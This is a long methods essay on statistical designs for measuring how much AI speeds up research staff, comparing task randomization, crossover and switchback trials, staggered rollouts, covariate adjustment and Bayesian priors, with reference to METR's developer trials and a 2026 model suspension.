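If precision were all that mattered, the example lab should always randomize tasks. But a trial that randomizes tasks holds the list of tasks fixed, so it misses any effect of choosing different tasks, which may be one of the main things people do with AI.

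Suppose a researcher splits the week equally between data analysis and theory, and AI makes the analysis three times as fast but doesn't speed up the theory. A task trial would show a 3× speedup on half of the tasks and none on the rest, or 1.5× in total hours for the same work. But a researcher who always had AI might drop most of the theory and do analysis all week. If the extra analysis were as valuable as the theory it replaced, output would rise to as much as 3× its original level. If the lab already had more analysis than it needed, the gain would be far smaller and might fall below 1.5×. The task trial can't show which case applies, because its participants weren't free to switch from theory to analysis.

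METR's late-2025 trial covered more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Some developers reported that they attempted different kinds of work when they had AI agents, choosing tasks the agents were good at. This makes the tasks in the trial different from the tasks outside it.

AI can also change what people produce for the same task. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI. In the earlier trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although a difference that large could be due to chance. One of them put more work into a project's Python tooling than he otherwise would have. Hours per task understate the benefit of AI if such extra work is useful, but if it is padding, it is fair to count the time spent on it.

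Effects can also carry over from one task to later ones. A researcher who lets AI write a module on Monday may understand it less well on Thursday, when they are randomly assigned to extend it without AI. The delay makes working without AI look slower, even though using AI on Monday caused it. Gains can carry over too. For example, someone might use AI to write a script and then run it on every later task, including those where AI is not allowed.

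Randomizing people captures most of this, since each person works either with or without AI for the whole trial and the lab measures whatever they produce. METR lists this design as an option for its future work and expects it to reduce the problem of people being selective about which tasks they list. But METR also expects it to have less statistical power, and to make recruitment harder because people risk losing AI for all of their work instead of half.

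The loss of power matters less if the effect is large. If AI makes researchers 2× as productive, 65 of them are enough to show that it helps, and at Kwa's central estimate of 2.5×, about 40 are enough. The example lab could therefore run a trial that withheld all AI with a fraction of its staff. If it withheld only the latest model, for an effect of around 1.17×, it would need about 1,300 researchers. To detect an effect that small, it has to randomize tasks or have each researcher work some weeks with the model and some without, so that lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison.

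## Giving each researcher periods with and without AI

In a crossover trial, each researcher works some periods with AI and some without, in random order. If all 300 of the example lab's researchers took part, the lab could detect a speedup as small as about 1.15×, compared with 1.38× if each person stayed in one condition throughout. However, work done in one period affects the next, and statistical analysis can do little to correct for this.

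### The two-period crossover

The simplest version has two periods, which we take to be four weeks each. A computer randomly picks half of the researchers to have AI first, and the rest have it second. Nobody counts output during a gap after the switch, so that the effects of the first period can fade. For each person, the analyst subtracts log output without AI from log output with it, averages these differences within each group, and then averages the two group averages.

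That last step removes changes that affect everyone. Suppose AI gives a 1.5× speedup, or 0.41 in logs, and a new computing cluster raises everybody's log output by 0.10 in the second period. People who had AI first show a difference of 0.31, because the cluster helped them only when they were without AI. People who had AI second show 0.51. The average is 0.41, the true effect of AI. If everyone had had AI first, the lab would have measured 0.31, or 1.36×, and could not have told how much the cluster contributed.

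Comparing each researcher's periods with and without AI works only if changes during the trial help people equally in both. If a better model arrives halfway through, the estimate is an average of what the old and new models add.

### How many people it needs

Let s² be the variance of log output across people and periods, and let ρ be the correlation between one person's two periods. A share ρ of the variance then comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from each person's good and bad periods. Subtracting one period from the other cancels the lasting part and leaves two lots of the rest, so each person's difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ)s². Averaging over N people gives:

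variance = 2(1 − ρ)s²/N

The parallel trial's variance is 4s²/N. Dividing one by the other shows that a crossover needs this fraction of the people:

(1 − ρ)/2

Even when ρ is zero, a crossover needs only half as many people, because each person supplies data for both conditions. In the example lab, lasting differences between people account for 0.64 (0.8²) of a total variance of 1.0, so ρ is 0.64 and a crossover needs 18% as many people.

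With all 300 researchers, the standard error is √(0.72/300), or 0.049, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.137, or 1.15×. With 60 researchers, the minimum detectable effect is 0.307, or 1.36×. So a crossover trial with 60 researchers can detect a slightly smaller effect than a parallel trial with 300.

The figure for 60 people assumes that AI helps everyone equally. If log speedups vary with the assumed standard deviation of 0.4, each person's difference has an extra variance of 0.16. The standard error becomes √(0.88/60), or 0.121, and the minimum detectable speedup rises from 1.36× to 1.40×. (For a claim about only the lab's own 300 researchers, it is 1.39×.)

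| True speedup | Researchers, parallel trial | Researchers, crossover | Researchers, crossover with varying benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3,460 | 620 | 760 |
| 1.17× | 1,300 | 230 | 280 |
| 1.2× | 940 | 170 | 210 |
| 1.5× | 190 | 34 | 42 |

The 1.17× row is the rough estimate of what one quarter's improvement in models adds. A crossover brings it just within the lab's reach.

The analyst has to use the within-person differences to get this precision. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments and found that 60 presented their outcomes as if they came from two separate groups of patients. Analyzing the example lab's data that way would raise the minimum detectable speedup from 1.15× to 1.26×.

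### What carries over, and what people put off

A researcher who loses AI on Monday still has the scripts and experiment plans that AI wrote the week before. Suppose a share λ of the log speedup persists into a period without AI. People who had AI first then show a difference of only (1 − λ)δ, people who had it second show the full δ, and the trial estimates:

(1 − λ/2) × δ

If λ is 0.3, a true speedup of 1.5× looks like 1.41×.

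Everyone in a withholding trial was already using AI before it began, which is a further problem that most drug trials don't have. People who start without AI also carry over what AI wrote for them, so the factor becomes 1 − λ for both groups, and a true effect of 1.5× looks like 1.33×.

A gap between periods helps with leftovers from the previous period that people use up quickly. Researchers can't stop working for a week, so in practice the gap is the start of each period, when the new rule already applies but the output doesn't count. In the example lab, ignoring the first week of each four-week period raises the minimum detectable speedup for 300 people only slightly, from 1.15× to at most 1.17×.

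If AI has been writing a codebase for two years, no gap between periods is long enough to remove its effects. Li and colleagues warn against crossover trials for treatments such as vaccines, which change the participant permanently. A crossover trial therefore can't show how fast the staff would be if they had never had AI.

Lost skills can bias the result in the other direction. Researchers who are out of practice may be very slow in their first fortnight without AI and then improve, so a trial with short periods would show a larger speedup from AI than one with long periods. Neither result is wrong, because the short trial measures the effect of an outage, while the long one comes closer to measuring how people would work if they had adapted. Researchers returning to AI after a month may also need a few days to catch up with changes in the tools.

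A more awkward problem is that people plan ahead. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that results in one period do not depend on the conditions that come later. That is reasonable in their example of a ride-hailing passenger, who doesn't know the price in the next hour. But researchers in a two-period crossover know exactly when they will get AI back, and can leave the hard tasks until then. If AI has no effect, but people shift a tenth of their output from the period without AI to the period with it, the ratio of output with AI to output without it is 1.1/0.9, and the trial would show a speedup of 1.22×. Researchers could also have AI write a month's worth of scripts just before they lose access to it.

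If the lab times tasks instead of measuring output, postponement has the opposite effect, because more of the hard tasks are done in the periods with AI, which makes work with AI look slow. The lab can limit this by having researchers commit to a list of tasks for each period before it announces the order of the periods.

Some projects are too long for a crossover trial. Without AI, a researcher in the example lab tests five ideas a year, or about one every ten weeks. In a trial with four-week periods, most ideas would begin in one condition and end in the other, and crediting each idea to the period it ended in would be close to arbitrary. A crossover can measure how fast people do tasks that take a few days, but not whether AI helps them make more discoveries.

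Missing data also reduces power more than it would in a parallel trial, as Li and colleagues note. A person who leaves after one period, or who refuses to work without AI, provides no within-person comparison.

### Why testing for carryover first makes things worse

Checking for carryover before choosing the analysis seems sensible, and a procedure of this kind, which Grizzle proposed in 1965, became standard in medical statistics. The analyst first adds up each person's results from the two periods and compares the totals between the two groups. Everyone has had both conditions, so the totals should differ only if the order mattered. If they don't differ significantly, the analyst uses the within-person differences; if they do, the analyst discards the second period and treats the first as a parallel trial.

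In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that this procedure produces far too many false positives. Suppose that, by chance, more of the lab's prolific researchers end up in the group that has AI first. That group's totals are higher, so the test indicates carryover. The analyst then discards the within-person differences, which the imbalance didn't affect, and compares the groups in the first period. The more prolific group had AI in that period, so AI appears to work very well.

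Senn (2020) demonstrates this in *Testing Times* with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients, with neither a treatment effect nor carryover. The within-person analysis gave 50 significant results, as it should at the 5% level, while the two-stage procedure gave 91. The first-stage test wrongly detected carryover in 99 trials, and the first-period comparison was also significant in 48 of those, a false positive rate of nearly 50% for the second stage after such an error.

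The first-stage test also has very little power, because it compares totals, which contain all the lasting differences between people. At the 10% significance level that statisticians usually chose for it, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting carryover among the example lab's 300 researchers only if the carryover was at least as large as a 1.68× speedup. The same trial can detect an AI effect of 1.15×. Finding no carryover therefore provides almost no reassurance.

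Adding a carryover term to the regression doesn't help either. With two periods, the only unbiased estimate left is the first-period comparison, so the lab is back to 1.38×. In the simulations in *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors*, a model with such a term likewise had no more power than a simple test on the first period.

Senn advises deciding before the trial, from knowledge of the treatment, whether carryover will be small. If so, the lab should allow an adequate gap and analyze the within-person differences as if there were no carryover. If not, it should choose another design. For anyone who tests for carryover anyway and finds it, Senn's only further advice is to use a stricter significance level. The advice still needs repeating, since Senn (2022), in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure*, was still objecting to the procedure more than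 30 years after Freeman's paper.

The within-person analysis tolerates more carryover than one might expect, at least for detecting an effect. According to Willan, in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, it has more power than the first-period comparison as long as carryover, as a share of the treatment effect, is below:

2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

At a ρ of 0.64, that threshold is 1.15, so the carryover effect of AI would have to be larger than the effect of AI itself before the lab gained power by discarding half its data. A trial with high power can still give an inaccurate estimate, however. If λ were 1 for the people who had AI first, the trial would have a good chance of showing that AI helps, but its estimate of the log speedup would be half the true value.

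### Blocks of a day, a week or a month

A crossover can have more than two periods. Technology companies often run switchback experiments, which turn a treatment on and off repeatedly. Research on these experiments is mostly about how long each block should last.

Short blocks lose more data to carryover. If the lab flips a coin for each person at the start of every block, people switch conditions more often when blocks are shorter. After each switch, the analyst discards that person's working days until the earlier effects have faded.

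| Block length | Coin flips per person in eight weeks | Usable days if effects last two working days | Usable days if effects last a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 40 | 25% | 3% |
| One week | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| Four weeks | 2 | 95% | 88% |

Bojinov and colleagues derived the design with the best worst-case performance, which randomizes again about once per carryover length. If the effects of AI access last about a week after it ends, the lab would assign AI access by the week. Assigning it by the day would suit the example lab poorly in any case, because the average task there takes 20 hours and would usually span several assignments.

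Long blocks have a drawback too. They can make the comparison noisier, depending on how long people's good and bad spells last. If a researcher's output in one week doesn't predict their output in the next, block length doesn't affect the noise, because eight weeks of data are equally informative in any order. But spells in research probably last longer than a week, since a stubborn bug or a promising result affects several weeks in a row. A person's adjacent weeks are then similar, so comparing them cancels most of the spell's effect, but comparing one month with the next does not.

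Suppose the correlation between a person's log output in adjacent weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week, and the noise in the four-week design is the same as before. If 60 people each work one week with AI and one without in every pair of weeks, in random order, the minimum detectable speedup falls from 1.36× to 1.19×. Dropping the first two days of every week would raise it to 1.25× at most. Shorter blocks do not reduce the noise from variation in AI's benefit. With that variation included, the minimum is 1.25× for weekly blocks with no dropped days and 1.40× for four-week periods.

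Correlation between weeks also causes errors if an analyst treats each person's eight weekly records as independent. Under the same assumptions, with four-week periods, the analyst would get a significant result about 17% of the time when AI had no effect, instead of 5%. With weekly blocks, the confidence interval would be too wide. The analyst can avoid both errors by calculating one difference per person and basing the standard error on how much those differences vary between people.

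*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that such experiments can yield many observations but few independent treatment assignments. This matters most if the lab switches everyone at once, which it might do to keep the benefits of AI from spreading between colleagues. Eight weeks of data from 300 people then amount to eight observations. If we assume that lab-wide events give the lab's weekly log output a spread of 0.1, it could detect only speedups of at least 1.27× in those eight weeks, despite withholding AI from all its staff for half of them.

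If everyone switches together on a regular schedule, the switches can also line up with other cycles in the lab's work. For example, if the lab alternates weekly and has a deadline every second Friday, every deadline falls in the same condition. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) points out that any fixed block length carries this risk, and proposes blocks of random length. Staggering the switches so that half the staff have AI in any given week removes most of the risk. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) finds that balancing conditions across many units in this way also adds power, and proposes designs that keep the gain while allowing for carryover.

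If the schedule is balanced so that every pair of weeks includes one with AI, a researcher who spends the first week without it knows that it will return on Monday and can postpone work until then. The lab can prevent this by flipping a coin independently for each week and revealing the result only on Monday morning, though this gives up some precision. For tasks that take a few days, weekly blocks with concealed coin flips are probably the best choice for the example lab. If leftovers last much longer than a week, four-week periods with a gap are safer.

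### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest public equivalent to an on-off trial of a frontier model was unplanned. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been out for three days. No customer could use it for the next 19 days, and most of its users went back to the older Opus 4.8.

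*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used public GitHub records to compare 297 developers who had adopted Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua used a regression to compare the two phases with Fable 5 against the suspension between them, controlling for fixed differences between developers and changes common to everyone on a given day. Hua excluded the weekend after the cutoff and the day access returned, leaving gaps between the phases.

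Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything, and scaling up the estimate to account for this gives an increase of 2.7 points for pull requests that used it, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

This is weak evidence that the better model didn't help, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Developers were already merging about 92% of their pull requests, and the interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points. For the study to detect an effect reliably, Fable 5 would have had to get half of the remaining 8% merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the author considered the work finished. If Fable 5 let people finish in half the time, the merge rate might not change.

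Hua couldn't estimate how the suspension affected the number of merged pull requests, because the comparison group's activity fell for reasons connected with how it was sampled. A separate analysis of six model upgrades found that developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That analysis had enough power to detect an increase of about 11%, so it is better evidence against a large immediate jump in output. But it covers only the first week with each new model, and the developers chose whether to switch.

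The effect of a single upgrade is even harder to detect. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-point change in the merge rate would take between 650 and 1,500 developers who switched, but the largest upgrade in the study had 458.

The suspension had some of the advantages of a crossover, since the same people lost the model and then regained it, on dates they didn't choose. But they all lost it at once, so the only possible controls were people who had never adopted it. The study's check compares the weeks before Fable 5 came out with the suspension, two phases in which nobody had the model. The estimated difference was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but further from it than the main result.

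The two phases with Fable 5 also differed a lot. The first lasted three days, and 82% of the developers' pull requests named the model. In the second, that share fell to 27%, and a new Sonnet model, the July 4 holiday and a cap on Fable 5 usage all affected what people did. Most pull requests don't name a model, and the main estimate is based on about 7% of the ones these developers opened.

The records also show carryover. Hua checked the saved code changes behind a sample of pull requests from the upgrade analysis. After an upgrade, 43% of the pull requests with a traceable model also included changes that named another model, compared with 31% before. Some people had evidently started work with the old model and finished it with the new one.

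A lab could avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who loses access to a model and when, and by checking its own logs to see which model people used for all of their work.

### Staggering access to a new model

A lab that doesn't want to take AI away from anyone can instead randomize who gets a new model first. Each week or month, the analyst compares people who have it with people who are still waiting. Everyone eventually gets the new model, and nobody has to work without AI.

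A staggered rollout needs more data than a crossover because each person changes condition only once. Suppose the example lab records everyone's output for four weeks, gives the new model to a random half of its 300 researchers, and gives it to the rest four weeks later. The minimum detectable effect from comparing the two halves' changes in output is 1.32×. Recording output for another four weeks after everyone has the model lowers this to 1.27×. With four waves at four-week intervals, the trial could detect an effect of 1.17×, roughly the effect of one quarter's improvement.

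However, four waves take 20 weeks, and new models come out faster than that. Hua's list of releases shows Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 about 60 days later. By the time the last group got the new model, the first would want its successor. Shorter intervals would help, but people need time to learn a new model and to finish work they started with the old one.

Learning also complicates the analysis. A common shortcut is to use everyone whose condition isn't changing as a control, including people who already have the model. If those people are still getting better at using it, their improvement is subtracted from that of the group that has just received it, and the estimate is too low. Comparing each new group only with people who are still waiting avoids this, but leaves out the data from after the last group gets access.

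### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A new policy at Anthropic at first sight resembles a withholding trial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes that passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and then argues that 14 days is far too short.

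BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the measure is meant to slow AI's contribution to its own improvement, and that Anthropic may lengthen the measure.

As announced, the two-week wait would reveal little about how much a new model speeds up research, because all capabilities researchers go without the model at the same time and then all get it at once. The lab could compare each person's output before and after day 14, and with enough people the interval around the estimate would be narrow, because each person serves as their own control. But there would be no concurrent control, since nobody would be doing the same work at the same time without the model. If a large training run ended on day 15 and freed up chips, the extra experiments would look like an effect of the new model. Staff who don't work on capabilities may use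 the model during the wait, but they can't serve as a comparison group because they do different work and weren't chosen at random.

The lab could fix this by staggering the end of the wait. On day 15, it could give the model to a random half of its capabilities researchers and have the others wait another four weeks. This would still honor the commitment, which sets only a minimum wait. In a lab the size of the example, one round could detect a speedup of about 1.3×, so it would probably miss the effect of a typical new model but detect an unusually large one.

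## Reducing noise without adding people

The example lab can also make a trial more precise by using information it already has or can easily collect. In a parallel trial with all 300 researchers, adjusting for past output alone would lower the minimum detectable speedup from 1.38× to about 1.26×. This method, called covariate adjustment, uses information recorded before randomization to remove predictable differences from the comparison.

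### Forecasts of task time

Suppose one task takes 30 hours without AI and another takes 5 hours with it. Most of that sixfold gap may reflect the size of the tasks. If the researchers had forecast that the tasks would take 25 and 6 hours without AI, the analyst could divide each task's actual time by its forecast, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 1.4.

The saving depends on R², the share of the variance in log task time that the forecasts explain:

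tasks needed with forecasts = tasks needed without × (1 − R²)

Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* uses the inverse, 1/(1 − R²), which is how many times as much data an unadjusted trial would need for the same precision. The example lab's residual spread of 0.62 is what remains after adjusting for forecasts, so the 360 tasks it needs to detect a 1.2× speedup already include this saving. Applying the formula to them again would count the saving twice. The table shows what the lab would need without forecasts.

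| R² of the forecasts | Spread of log task time without forecasts | Tasks needed without forecasts | Tasks needed with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 520 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 730 | 360 |
| 0.7 | 1.13 | 1,200 | 360 |

In METR's early-2025 trial, the R² between forecast and actual task times, both in logs, was probably between 0.4 and 0.5. Becker and colleagues report correlations of 0.59 and 0.64 between forecast and actual times, which square to 0.35 and 0.41. These correlations use raw times, but the trial's regression used logs. If forecasts and times are both roughly lognormal, the published spread of the forecasts implies a somewhat higher R² on the log scale. With an R² of 0.45, METR would have needed about 450 tasks instead of 246 to get the same precision without forecasts.

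That is a good result by the standards of other fields. *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2013) cites a review of eight social experiments in which R² exceeded 0.3 only for achievement test scores and Medicaid costs, and only when the covariates included an earlier value of the same outcome.

Inaccurate forecasts of task time do little harm if they are made before random assignment, because they only leave more noise in the comparison, but forecasts made afterward can bias the result. METR's programmers expected AI to cut task times by 24%. If they had known which tasks allowed AI and lowered their forecasts for those tasks by 24%, a regression that treated the forecasts as accurate would have estimated a 57% slowdown instead of 19%.

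Forecasts can also influence the hours people report. Someone who forecast eight hours and didn't keep careful records may well write down eight. If the reported time, on a log scale, is 80% the true time and 20% the forecast, a 1.5× speedup looks like 1.38×. Adjusting for forecasts then seems to work especially well, because they predict the reported times better than the true ones.

A second forecast, of the time with AI, is worth collecting because the difference between the two may show where AI helps. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where programmers had predicted large savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 12% where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% elsewhere. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced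 a larger difference, so the contrast is probably overstated.

An AI model could also forecast each task from its description before the coin flip. If adding this forecast raised R² from 0.45 to 0.6, the example lab would need about 260 tasks instead of 360. The lab could check for this improvement beforehand by having the model forecast a few hundred old tasks from their original descriptions, without access to the finished work.

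### Past output

When a trial randomizes people, the natural covariate is what each person produced before it began. Technology companies call this method CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, report that it cut variance by about half in experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The analyst calculates, for each person:

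adjusted output = output − θ × (past output − average past output)

Here θ is the slope from a regression of output on past output. The adjustment lowers the measured output of people who usually produce a lot and raises it for those who usually produce little. If the correlation between past and current log output is ρ, the variance falls from s² to (1 − ρ²)s².

| Correlation with past output | Variance remaining | Minimum detectable speedup with 300 researchers | Researchers needed to detect 1.2× |
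|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.38× | 940 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.36× | 860 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.32× | 710 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.26× | 480 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.21× | 340 |

Under the example lab's assumptions, researchers' output during the trial would have a correlation of 0.64 with their output in one earlier period of the same length, and 0.71 with their average over two. If the ups and downs of different periods are unrelated, adding more periods can't raise the correlation above 0.8, because past output can help predict only the lasting differences between people. Even with a correlation of 0.8, the lab would need slightly more than its entire staff to detect a 1.2× speedup.

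Some analysts subtract past output from current output, which sets θ to 1. This adds the earlier period's noise to the comparison, and if the correlation is below 0.5, it is less precise than ignoring past output. In the staggered rollout with two groups and one earlier period, comparing changes in output gave a minimum detectable speedup of 1.32×. Estimating θ would lower that to 1.28×.

Past output is a poor predictor of current output when AI has just changed how people work, as it had for some developers in METR's late-2025 trial. A slow coder who started running five agents in May could now merge more code than the people who merged the most in April. If the correlation between past and current output drops to 0.3, the adjustment reduces the required sample by only 9%. The lab can check this by correlating each person's output before and after its last major model release. If the correlation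 is low, it should use only the most recent records.

Taking AI away lowers the correlation further, though by a smaller amount, because past output reflects how well people use AI as well as how productive they are without it. With the assumed spread of 0.4 in log speedup, the correlation for people who lose AI falls from 0.64 to about 0.59, provided that the benefit of AI is unrelated to underlying productivity.

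Adjusting for researchers' past results helps very little when the outcome is rare. At half a major result per person per year, most counts are zero, so one year's count has a correlation of only about 0.24 with the next, even though the lab's researchers differ a lot. Adjusting for last year's count would reduce the required sample by 6%. Microsoft has seen similarly small gains, with more than two thirds of the metrics for one part of a product gaining the equivalent of 5% more data or less.

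### Adjusting when the groups are unequal

If a lab withholds AI from only 30 of its 300 researchers, ordinary regression can make the estimate worse, as the statistician David Freedman pointed out in 2008. It uses one slope for everybody, and the larger group mostly determines that slope. But the smaller group's average usually lies further from the overall average, so it needs the larger correction.

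Lin gives an example in which a one-point difference in the covariate predicts a 10-point difference in the outcome in one group and a 2-point difference in the other. The first group is nine times as large, and its average on the covariate happens to be one point below that of the whole sample. The correct adjustment adds 28 points to the estimated effect, but ordinary regression adds about 92.

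The remedy is to give each condition its own slope:

log output = a + b × AI + c × P + d × AI × P + error

P is a person's past log output minus the trial average, and b is the estimated effect of AI. Lin proved that, in large samples, this version, which fits separate slopes for the two groups, is never less precise than making no adjustment. Lin also simulated trials designed to be difficult for regression, with 1,000 subjects, three quarters of whom received the treatment. Ordinary regression raised the standard error from 0.093 without adjustment to 0.171, while separate slopes lowered it to about 0.08. With groups of equal size, both methods improved precision by the same amount.

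In a withholding trial, the slope relating past output to output during the trial could easily differ between researchers with and without AI. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. If AI also helps less productive researchers more, the slope will be flatter among those who have it.

This work also answers part of an objection to METR's analysis. Recht describes METR's regression as assuming that a task's typical time without AI is a constant times its forecast, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Lin's result holds even if the regression model is wrong, because it relies on random assignment. It does require that one task's condition has no effect on another task. Recht argues that METR's trial violated that assumption too, and adjusting for forecasts cannot fix such a violation.

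Thirty people without AI are too few to estimate separate slopes for many covariates. Researchers may also be tempted to try several sets of covariates and report the most pleasing result, which Lin considers one of the strongest arguments for unadjusted estimates. The lab should choose one or two covariates before the trial and publish the unadjusted estimate as well. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) shows that Lin's method belongs to a broader family that also allows nonlinear predictions, but with 300 people, a straight line is probably enough.

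### Matching similar tasks, people and teams

Blocking makes an unlucky assignment less likely, whereas regression corrects for one afterwards. It sorts similar tasks or people into groups and gives AI to half of each group. In the simplest case, the groups are pairs, and a coin flip decides which member of each pair gets AI. If log outcomes within pairs have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs (1 − ρ) times as many units as it would without pairing.

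If the lab pairs tasks by their forecasts, this saving is about the same as the saving from putting the forecasts in a regression. Blocking adds something only because regression uses up a little information when it corrects for chance imbalances. With N units and K covariates, that multiplies the variance by about:

(N − 3) / (N − K − 3)

Adjusting for five covariates carries a penalty of 2% with 300 people but 23% with 30 teams. Blocking is therefore most useful when the lab randomizes teams. Without adjustment, a trial with 30 teams of ten could detect a speedup as small as 1.59×. Pairing teams with similar past output lowers this to 1.40× if the pairing accounts for half the variance between teams. The 1.40× figure includes a small penalty for estimating the spread from only 15 pairs.

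METR tried blocking early in its 2025 trial but dropped it after 25 tasks because the programmers' task lists were too short. A block needs several similar tasks at once. If a researcher in the example lab had only a 5-hour task and a 35-hour task this week, the two would be a poor match for a block. The researcher would also know the second task's condition as soon as the computer revealed the first task's condition.

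Becker and colleagues switched to coin flips, and the resulting uneven split provided about 1% less information than an even one would have.

A large lab can avoid short lists by matching tasks across people. Every Monday, the example lab could sort all 600 of the week's tasks by forecast, pair neighbors and flip a coin for each pair. The tasks in a pair would usually belong to different researchers, which matters little if the forecasts already reflect how fast each person works. The analysis should compare tasks within pairs, because ignoring the pairing will make the reported interval too wide.

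### Measuring for more periods

In a parallel trial, the lab can also measure each person's output over several periods and take the average. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argues that economists do this too rarely, since most of their experiments use one survey before the treatment and one after. The variance of each person's average follows the earlier formula for team averages, with periods in place of teammates and ρ as the correlation between any two periods. Extra periods help most when ρ is low, because each one then adds mostly new information. With a ρ of 0.2, measuring four periods instead of one would lower the minimum detectable speedup for 300 people from 1.38× to 1.23×. With the example lab's ρ of 0.64, the minimum would fall only to 1.32×.

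*Your RCT Has a Power Problem*, a blog post about McKenzie's paper, gives correlations between periods of 0.16 to 0.39 for the monthly profits of small businesses and 0.60 to 0.80 for test scores. The correlation for researchers' output in the example lab is closer to that of test scores, so measuring more periods does little by itself. Extra periods help much more when the analyst also adjusts for past output, which removes the lasting differences between researchers that extra periods can't average out. The table gives the minimum detectable speedup for 300 researchers when all periods are four weeks long.

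| Periods during the trial | No past output | One past period | Four past periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38× | 1.28× | 1.24× |
| 2 | 1.34× | 1.23× | 1.18× |
| 4 | 1.32× | 1.20× | 1.14× |

With four periods before the trial and four during it, a parallel trial is about as precise as the two-period crossover, which could detect an effect of 1.15×. The earlier periods require no new data collection if the lab has kept good records. During the trial, half the staff must work without AI for 16 weeks, whereas in the crossover everyone works without it for four weeks.

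Dividing the same 16 weeks into smaller pieces adds no information. *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie's World Bank summary of the published paper, explains that three monthly profit figures give the same power as one accurate figure for the whole quarter. Covering more time or recording it more accurately does increase power. Weekly logs are still better than a questionnaire at the end of the quarter, because people forget.

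The table is based on the assumption that two periods four months apart are as similar as two adjacent ones. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, derive formulas without this assumption. According to Lewis (2026), in *McKenzie Told You to Add More Survey Rounds*, they show that the assumption leads people to plan long studies with too little power. Suppose a researcher's good and bad spells outlast a four-week period, so that the temporary part of output has a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent periods, and this correlation halves with each further period. The bottom right figure then rises from 1.14× to about 1.18×.

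### Pooling people and successive trials

A hierarchical model treats each person's log speedup as a draw from a bell curve, and estimates the center and spread of that curve along with the individual speedups. It pulls every individual estimate toward the average, and pulls hardest on those with the least data. With τ for the spread of log speedups between people and SE for the standard error of one person's own estimate, the weight on that person's own data is:

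τ² / (τ² + SE²)

After ten weeks of randomized tasks, each researcher in the example lab has done 20 tasks, which gives an SE of 0.28. At a τ of 0.4, the weight is 0.68. If the average speedup is 1.5× and one researcher's tasks show 3×, the model's estimate for that person is 2.4×.

Pooling people in one model helps show who benefits from AI. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, suggests such a model to statistics students working with METR's early-2025 data, and TFD fitted one to the late-2025 data. TFD estimated that AI cut task times by 7% on average, and by 25% for the developer who gained the most. But pooling does little to make the average more precise, especially when everyone has done a similar number of tasks.

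To make the average more precise, the model needs information from outside the trial. In a Bayesian model this comes from the prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed beforehand. If the prior is a bell curve with center m and spread p, the result is a weighted average:

result = (estimate/SE² + m/p²) / (1/SE² + 1/p²)

Suppose the parallel trial with all 300 researchers, analyzed without using their past output, estimates a 1.2× speedup. The table shows that estimate combined with three priors.

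| Prior | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20× | 0.96× to 1.50× |
| Centered on 1×, with a spread of 0.2 | 1.15× | 0.94× to 1.39× |
| Centered on 2×, with a spread of 0.2 | 1.36× | 1.12× to 1.66× |

With the optimistic prior, the same data appear to show that AI helps. A prior with a spread of 0.2 has as much influence as data from another 100 researchers. Using such a prior may be reasonable if it comes from good evidence, but a survey in which staff guess their own speedup is not good enough. Anyone who publishes such a result should also report it with a skeptical prior and with no prior.

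An earlier trial in the same lab is a better basis for a prior, though it loses value as models improve. By the rough estimate from Kwa's figures, one quarter's improvement adds 0.16 to the log speedup. If the analyst expects the speedup to move by about that much between two trials, in either direction, an earlier trial with 300 people counts for about 100 people in the new one, or 23 if the expected movement is 0.4. If the speedup mostly rises, centering the prior on the old result will also pull the new estimate down.

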